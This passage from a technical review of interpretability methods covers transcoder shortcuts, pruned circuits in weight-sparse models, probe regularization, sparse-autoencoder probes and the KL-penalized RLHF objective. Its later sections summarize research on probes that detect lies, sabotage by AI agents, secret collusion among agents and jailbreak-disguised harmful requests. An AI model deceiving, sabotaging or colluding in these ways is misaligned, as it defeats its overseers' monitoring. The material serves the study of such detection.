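where a is the latent's activation, c is a constant, and W contains all the vectors it writes, laid end to end. Suppose the activation is 1 and the latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The combined length is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents that each write one such vector have a total of 2. Over ten layers, the totals are 3.16 and 10.

These totals apply where tanh is nearly linear. For strongly active latents, tanh levels off and the shortcut's relative penalty falls, because a single latent adds about λ to the loss however many layers it writes to, while two latents add about 2λ. TopK produces the same one-to-two ratio because it counts only active latents. Combining the lengths across layers therefore makes separate steps look like one. Crosscoders had the opposite problem, since adding the lengths for the two models made shared concepts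 look separate.

Sometimes a single latent for several layers is correct, because those layers act together like one large MLP to build up a single feature. Lange and colleagues suggest testing this by blocking what the first layer passes to the second. If the behavior persists, the layers were contributing to the feature independently. Otherwise, the second layer was using the first layer's result, and the circuit needs at least two steps.

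They thought the most promising repair was to add up the lengths separately for each layer, so that writing to two layers would count as 2. They had not tested it, but another researcher tried a version on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers. This may be because the sum was still inside a tanh, which caps the penalty for any one latent. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. Training would also take less compute, but shortcuts would still be possible within those layers.

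### Does the same collapse happen in language models?

A language model's true steps aren't known, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions. If early latents do computation that the model does in later layers, a cross-layer transcoder should have more active latents in the early layers than per-layer transcoders do, and its circuits should depend more on those layers.

To test the first prediction, they trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though training minimized their summed loss in the same way, so the activations themselves are unlikely to have caused the imbalance.

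They tested the second prediction on several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the top output came from layers 0 and 1, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily through the model. This evidence is weaker because the transcoders came from two teams, so other differences in training could partly explain the result.

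The two tools also gave different explanations of the same behavior. Gemma can complete a phrase from the MIT software license, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph had one group of latents for forms of "sell" and another for present-tense verbs. The verb group was not specific to licenses, since it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it made the model write "selling" instead, and a similar intervention worked on an invented license. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to this group and consisted mostly of connections from early latents for particular tokens. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model uses general grammar plus some memorization, whereas the cross-layer graph suggests memorization alone.

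Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be right and the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate step. The steering result makes that less likely because it shows that the verb direction can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to complete the license. Lange and colleagues also note that lookup tables may be impractical for tasks with far more than 16 possible inputs.

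In online discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it makes a circuit predict the wrong behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy replacements on values other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues agreed that this test would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two models could multiply by different methods and still agree on every input. Good predictions on new inputs may be enough for forecasting behavior, but determining whether a model worked through an intermediate calculation or recalled the answer requires a circuit that is faithful to the model's steps.

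One reader raised two other objections about how much the examples prove. The reader first asked whether a one-step replacement was a fault, since a single layer can compute the Boolean function correctly. Lange and colleagues replied that the replacement is meant to explain how this particular model computes the function, which it does in two steps. The reader also suggested that the license example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. They answered that the loss function encourages such omissions in the middle layers, and said they were working on more cases.

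### Later tests of transcoders

Newer results suggest that the collapse is not always as extreme as in GPT-2. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and let training distribute 360 active latents per token across the layers. Layer 16, in the part of the model hardest to reconstruct, received the most, about 14. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received almost as many, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to how easily those layers can write to later ones. A JumpReLU version also peaked at layer 16.

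Zhuo and colleagues judged their circuits partly by the replacement score, which is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error term. Shorter paths raise this score even if the share lost to errors at each step stays the same. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, about 80% of the influence on a typical node came from non-error sources with the cross-layer transcoder, and 78% with per-layer transcoders. Compounding those fractions over the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps gives 0.60 and 0.40, while the actual replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. This calculation is rough, because the path lengths and the scores may not describe the same prompts, but it suggests that most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage could come from having fewer steps. A transcoder can therefore score better by skipping a step the model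 takes.

Per-layer transcoders don't necessarily follow the model's own steps either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used Olah's idea to compare the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in the original MLP, and the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected if the model spreads features over shared neurons, so a similarity of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong.

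Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined cross-layer transcoders for two small models. The larger the share of a latent's output that went to later layers, the less the latent resembled any real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shortcut latents would produce this pattern, but so would genuine features that the model spreads over many neurons. They call the finding preliminary, and they did not test whether the two models respond alike to larger interventions.

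Transcoders still appear to be better than SAEs at recovering a mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them in a model whose true components are known. The vectors transcoders wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for SAE decoders. An SAE receives its target as its input and can copy it using convenient directions, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to many inputs. This requirement rules out some wrong solutions, but a similarity of 0.71 leaves room for others.

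A joint review by researchers at five organizations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both success and failure in tracing a model's own steps. When Gemma 2 2B named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included the intermediate step through Texas, as well as shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. For addition, there is evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and use trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task showed lookup-table latents for particular combinations of inputs instead. The review found that cross-layer transcoders generally got better replacement scores than per-layer ones, but it left open what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model.

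### Circuits from weight-sparse models

Training a model to be sparse from the start avoids the need for a replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which researchers can follow directly. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so researchers cannot simply apply the method to the largest models.

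Even a sparse model contains many parts that are irrelevant to any one task. Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target accuracy. They minimized the task error plus a penalty on the circuit's size, and froze every removed node at its average activation. At the same error, circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

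The strongest evidence for faithfulness came from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model use too few. Both errors occurred, and the second appeared in the full model as well as the pruned one. However, the researchers examined only three tasks by hand this way, and said their method of removing nodes was not a perfect test of faithfulness.

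In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But several experiments showed that pruning could produce a circuit that the original model did not use:

- **A meaningless task.** The researcher asked for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
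- **Missing attention.** In the original model, an attention head focused on the name when choosing a pronoun. The pruned circuit attended equally to every token, and worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
- **Changed meanings.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the original did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

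Another experiment tested pruned circuits on a kind of prompt not used for pruning. The prompts mentioned two people and required a pronoun for the first, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people had different genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 produced circuits that reached the required accuracy, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

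Part of the problem may be a normalization step just before the output, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Pruning removes many contributions, so the normalization amplifies the few that remain, and a signal that was weak in the original model can determine the circuit's answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. Their results on same-gender prompts improved in a larger model but got worse in a smaller one.

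These experiments don't directly invalidate OpenAI's circuits. The researcher set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones. But with averages, even the pronoun task would have needed around 100 nodes. The criticism also concerns the pruning, not weight-sparse training. It applies most to circuits supported only by their small size and correct answers, since the search selects for those two properties. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted errors that nobody had used to find it.

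The researcher expected, but had not tested, that attribution graphs would be more faithful than these pruned circuits, since graph pruning does not search directly for nodes that give the right output. Another researcher suggested that the search remove random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than always removing all of them. If it always removes all of them, it can choose a circuit for which the effects of the removals happen to cancel out. Varying the subset would make that harder, because the circuit would have to keep working whichever of those nodes were missing.

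## How does regularization change a probe's verdict?

Researchers may conclude from a probe's results that a model represents a concept, that it does so in particular neurons or layers, or that a particular direction represents the concept. They often penalize the probe's weights to limit overfitting, and the penalty affects each conclusion differently.

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the penalty can rotate the probe's direction or replace the neurons it uses with little effect on this score, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that the concept lies along the probe's direction or in those neurons.

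### Which direction represents the concept?

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations on texts with and without the concept, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. One standard linear probe has the weights

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is Fisher's discriminant, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the groups. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ, and w approaches the direction of the plain difference between the means. Ridge regression on labels coded 0 and 1 produces the same family of directions.

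Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently within each group. Their variances are 4 and 0.25, and their means differ by 1 and 0.5. The formula then divides each mean difference by its variance plus λ:

| λ | Weights | Angle from the first axis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.25, 2) | 83° | 0.79 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | 63° | 0.74 |
| 10 | (0.07, 0.05) | 34° | 0.68 |
| Very large | proportional to (1, 0.5) | 27° | 0.67 |

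Without a penalty, the probe gives the second number eight times the weight of the first, because the second varies so little that even a small shift in it is informative. With a very large penalty, the probe gives the second number half the weight of the first. The unpenalized weights separate the groups best, whereas the difference between the means describes how the average activation changes when the concept is present. The AUROC column assumes normally distributed activations.

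Multiplying the unpenalized weights (0.25, 2) by Σ gives the shifts, (1, 0.5). Multiplying the weights for λ = 1 by Σ gives (0.8, 0.1), which makes the first number's shift look eight times as large as the second's, when it is only twice as large. Those weights must be multiplied by Σ + λI instead, so a reader needs to know λ to recover the shifts.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A λ of 1 would therefore make the probe's direction nearly the same as the difference between the class means in Llama, but would have almost no effect in Gemma. They report λ as a multiple of the average variance rather than as a raw value.

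Sadeghi and Becker used this family of directions to compare probing with steering. They scored each direction as a detector of truthfulness or sentiment on held-out texts, then steered with it and measured the change in behavior. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In all three models, the best probe was not the best steering direction. In 59 of 60 cases, spanning ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference between the means as the best probe was. A researcher who tunes λ for detection and then steers with the resulting direction could therefore underestimate how much the concept affects the model's behavior.

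An unpenalized probe also has a problem with noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, consider the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. Ridge regression gives each one the weight

covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, and dividing by a tiny variance turns that into a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.01 without a penalty. One with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1. At λ = 10,000, the weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.0001.

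One experiment tested the effect of regularization on probes of Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 1900s. To test whether the model used a probe's direction, the researchers replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved toward the other person's. The unpenalized probe decoded birth years better, with a squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 at λ = 10,000. But swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the penalized direction lowered this error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained on the swaps themselves. Raising the penalty made the direction more faithful up to a point, then less faithful.

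The 0.07 makes the unpenalized probe look better than it is, because Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same prompts. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 8,000 prompts, an unpenalized regression would explain about half the variance of pure noise. Sampling noise is only part of the explanation, because the unpenalized probe also decoded best in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input of up to eight tokens. Its directions there were almost perpendicular to the ones that controlled the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention, which requires knowing what the model should output after a successful swap. That is easy for birth years and much harder for deception.

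Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, is also sensitive to the penalty. If a linear boundary can separate the groups perfectly and there is no penalty, the weights grow without limit. As *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains, their direction then approaches the one with the widest margin between the groups, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary. An appendix to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares four settings for a logistic truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, from a strong penalty to none. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the set of features with the largest weights changed so much that the study dropped the probe from its main analysis and used a truth direction with no penalty to set.

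Two kinds of penalized classifier sometimes find nearly the same direction, as *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) found in the later layers of a vision model that recognizes individual animals. Two directions can also have a low cosine similarity yet rank texts almost identically, if they differ mainly in dimensions where activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights each dimension by its variance when comparing truth probes. This weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another domain, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. A low cosine similarity between two probes is thus poor evidence that a model has two separate concepts of truth.

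### Which neurons carry it?

Researchers who want to locate a concept often use an L1 penalty, because it sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of neurons. Suppose neurons A and B carry nearly the same signal. Scaled to a variance of 1, they have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.81 and 0.80 with the label. Minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty with λ = 0.2 gives these weights:

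| Penalty | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Neuron A already accounts for nearly everything that neuron B could explain, so under L1, giving B any weight would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error. The squared penalty favors splitting the weight between them, since two weights of 0.5 add half as much to it as one weight of 1. With 100 labeled texts, the gap of 0.01 between the neurons' correlations with the label is about the size of the sampling noise. Another 100 texts could easily reverse it, and the L1 probe would then select B and leave out A. Switching off only the selected neuron may have no effect on the model's behavior, because the other one supplies the same signal.

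In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) directly limited each probe to at most k neurons, a method called k-sparse probing. They retrained each probe on its selected neurons, so no size penalty shrank the final weights. For small k, they could find the provably best subset of the neurons that passed an initial filter. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

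Success at k = 1 means that one neuron is enough to separate the examples in that dataset, but the neuron may also respond to other features. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations in the full data, and the rest were section headings. Such a neuron may also not be very important to the model. Switching off a single French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

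A probe may fail at k = 1 and succeed at k = 3 because the model spreads one feature over several neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found this for "social security", which three such neurons together identified almost perfectly. Or the feature may be a combination the researcher chose, such as "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron each for being alive, female and a soccer player. A k-sparse probe can also leave out redundant neurons like B, so Gurnee and colleagues say that listing all the important neurons requires removing those already found and searching again.

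Statisticians have a way to check how far such a list depends on the sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed fitting the selection method many times on parts of the data. For a probe, the procedure would be:

1. Draw a random half of the labeled texts.
2. Fit an L1 probe to them and record which neurons get nonzero weights.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Keep the neurons selected in more than a chosen share of the halves.

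Stability selection limits the rate of false selections, and researchers can repeat it at several values of λ to see which neurons it selects every time. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) describes earlier work that found the method more stable than the lasso in most of the scenarios tested. It can still miss near-duplicate neurons because some fits select one and some select the other. If neurons A and B each appear in half of the fits, both fall below a 60% threshold even though nearly every fit contains one of them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) extends the method to groups of related features, so that A and B can be counted together.

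Like other resampling methods, stability selection can't detect a bias that every sample shares. If every deceptive text in the dataset happens to end with a question mark, the probe fitted to each half of the data will select a neuron that responds to question marks.

### Does the model represent the concept at all?

The main reason to regularize a probe is that researchers often have fewer labeled texts than an activation has dimensions. A linear probe can then separate the training texts under almost any labeling, and a penalty on the weights limits this overfitting. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which used probes to check the actions of AI agents managing computer networks, varied the penalty on its classifiers. Probes on high-dimensional activations improved steadily as the penalty increased, whereas the AUROC of a simpler baseline varied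 by less than 0.01.

Even a good score on held-out texts may reflect what the probe has learned by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from an early language model called ELMo. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict that. A probe can only learn this control task by memorizing words. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

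| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labeling of the words. Hewitt and Liang also got more selective probes with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, but not consistently with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs. They warn that adjusting the penalty until training and test accuracy agree is not enough to make a probe selective, since it can memorize words that occur in both sets.

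Selectivity can also change a conclusion about layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but much more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 on the first). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognize.

These results favor weak probes when the question is whether a concept is easy to read from a model. If a weak probe fails, though, the concept may still be present in a form the probe can't detect. Comparisons with a control also require both probes to have the same freedom to fit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reuses the real probe's penalty for its control probe, whose labels are shuffled among hidden states at the same position in the reasoning. All 50 of the paper's main probes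 outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

### Sparse probes on SAE latents

Two teams tested in 2025 whether it helps to restrict a probe to a few interpretable latents of a sparse autoencoder, and both got mostly negative results. The reason to expect a benefit is that a probe that can use only latents such as "violence" and "threat" has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns in the training texts.

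In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with L2-penalized logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the full activations. For each logistic regression, they tried ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude and chose one using validation data.

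They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the other five methods would improve performance. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. The probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When they randomly flipped some of the training labels, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression. Repeating the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusion.

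In direct comparisons, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. On a set of 60 tasks, that share rose to 19.6% when each latent's value was its maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token, then fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes the final results as substantially more negative than the team's earlier ones.

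SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. A latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French translation, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. But a latent that fires on ungrammatical text did better than logistic regression on examples that a widely used dataset had apparently mislabeled.

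Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, and harmless ones that contained alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful prompt. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

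An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes using one SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, they fitted the familiar data nearly perfectly but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. After these results and those of other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still found the latents useful for checking data. One of the best latents for identifying harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such differences also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison may slightly favor it.

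### How much of the gap comes from sparsity?

These probes depend on the number of latents the SAE may activate, the number the probe may use, and the L1 penalty on the probe's weights. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. In one version, Smith and colleagues used L1 only to select latents, then retrained the probe on them without a penalty, and got results similar to those from selecting the latents with the largest mean differences.

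Probes that used more latents did better in both studies. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better probes, while the dictionaries' width made little difference. But using more latents can't restore information that the dictionary has lost. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which removes any limit on how many latents the probe draws on. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the second loss to 0.039.

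Some of the gap therefore arises before anyone fits the sparse probe. A higher L0 helps, so the dictionary's own sparsity limit probably contributes, but missing or wrong directions might too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect dictionary.

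A study of deception gives some idea of what happens without a small k. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's activations with probes on the latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer. When they trained and tested probes on the same dataset, both kinds averaged an AUROC of about 0.77 across four datasets. The dictionary seems to have kept most of the relevant information for familiar data, which fits the small loss Smith and colleagues measured on such data.

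### How researchers chose the penalty for deception probes

A safety team may use a deception probe as an alarm, so the probe has to detect kinds of deception missing from its training data. The penalty that gives the best score on familiar examples may not be the best one for detecting unfamiliar kinds of deception, and studies have chosen the penalty in different ways.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) rescaled every activation dimension to the same variance, which makes a given λ easier to compare across models, and found that λ = 1 worked best in a sweep. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so transfer between datasets was the harder problem. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which looked for signs that AI agents were secretly cooperating, tuned its probes for transfer by holding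 out one domain at a time for testing. It tried only a narrow range of fairly weak squared penalties and got its best results by stopping the fit after eight steps, before it had converged. Early stopping also keeps weights small, so a stronger penalty than any in that range might have helped.

In the largest of these projects, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried weight decay of 0 and 0.1 for each of four probe designs and selected 0 (no penalty) every time, according to an appendix. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labeled for statements the model should know to be false. Their strongest probes detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of test scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

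That result makes sense because each linear probe had nearly 153,000 training examples for about 4,100 weights, or 37 per weight, so overfitting was a smaller danger than in a study with 1,000 examples. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the settings on held-out rows from the same dataset, not on the agent scenarios, so they didn't test which penalty transfers best. The probes were also regularized in other ways. Training stopped once validation loss stopped improving, and one of the two strongest designs mixes its covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, which is similar to adding λI in the direction formula.

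A probe can also transfer poorly for reasons that no penalty would fix. Moustafa and colleagues trained deception probes on 1,000 examples and list the optimizer, learning rate and number of passes over the data, but no penalty. They tested both logistic regression and the plain difference between the means, which is what the direction formula gives for a very large λ, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the penalty could matter. In one layer of Mistral Small 3.1, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84 for lies told in a persuasion game, while the difference between the means had 0.44. For false denials of hazardous knowledge, the scores were 0.13 and 0.19. Both probes usually ranked these lies as more honest than the truthful answers, so a different λ would probably not have fixed them.

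## Whose preferences does a KL-penalized model express?

A KL penalty changes the language model itself, unlike the penalties in dictionaries, transcoders and probes. A formula gives the trained model's answers in terms of the raters' preferences, the reference model and β.

### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives it, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. Training maximizes

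Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Because r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Real training moves toward π* but may stop short of it.

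Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-reward response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters preferred one answer, the model would give it every time. In practice, training on reward alone tends to produce repetitive, less fluent text. The penalty prevents this and discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

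Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty on the grounds that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty is part of the problem's definition, not a patch added for stability. They also point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the divergence term, whereas some methods that minimize a divergence but aren't reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the Bayesian reading to discuss safety, where a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update of the pretrained model.

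### Two answers, 70% support

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer A to B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If 70% prefer A, the rewards differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula for π* then gives the odds of A in the trained model:

odds of A = (reference odds of A) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model answers A 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. With β = 1, the odds become 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, so the trained model answers A about 37% of the time. With β = 0.1, the second factor is 2.33 to the tenth power, about 4,800, and the model answers A about 99.9% of the time. The table also shows two other reference models:

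| Reference model's share for A | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.38 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 37% | 70% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 90% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 81% | 90% | 97% | 99.99% |

In the first row, the model gives A too rarely when β is above 0.38 and too often when β is below it. Above about 0.61, it gives B more often than A, although most people prefer A. The right value is 1 in the second row, and no value works in the third, because the reference model already gives A too often and the reward increases A's share further. One β for all prompts therefore can't make a model match public opinion, even with a perfect reward model.

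The Bayesian reading doesn't remove this problem. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. If the reference model's 20% is a prior belief that A is the better answer, 37% may be a reasonable posterior belief after one piece of evidence that favors A by 7 to 3, but it is a poor estimate of how many people prefer A.

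According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, where the main danger is exaggerating the majority. At β = 0.1, the answer preferred by an 80% majority is given 99.9999% of the time if the reference model is neutral. However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026). These figures therefore apply only if reward differences are the log-odds of human preference.

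### Matching the reward model's preferences

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Better data or a better reward model can't remove it. Stopping training early can reduce it, but the target of training is still biased.

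Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't help either. F-divergences measure the gap between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. Xiao and colleagues show that for any of them, the best policy is still the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. With KL, the model matches the reward model if β = 1 and the reference model is neutral, but with other f-divergences it generally doesn't match even under those conditions.

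They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the trained model almost never produces the response a minority prefers. This can happen when β is small or when the reference model is lopsided, since a response that starts with almost no probability ends with almost none unless its reward is high enough to compensate. To see how common lopsided reference models are, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

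Response length may explain part of this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten more tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. Two long responses can express the same view and still have very different probabilities, so the lopsided pairs don't necessarily show that the reference model has strong opinions.

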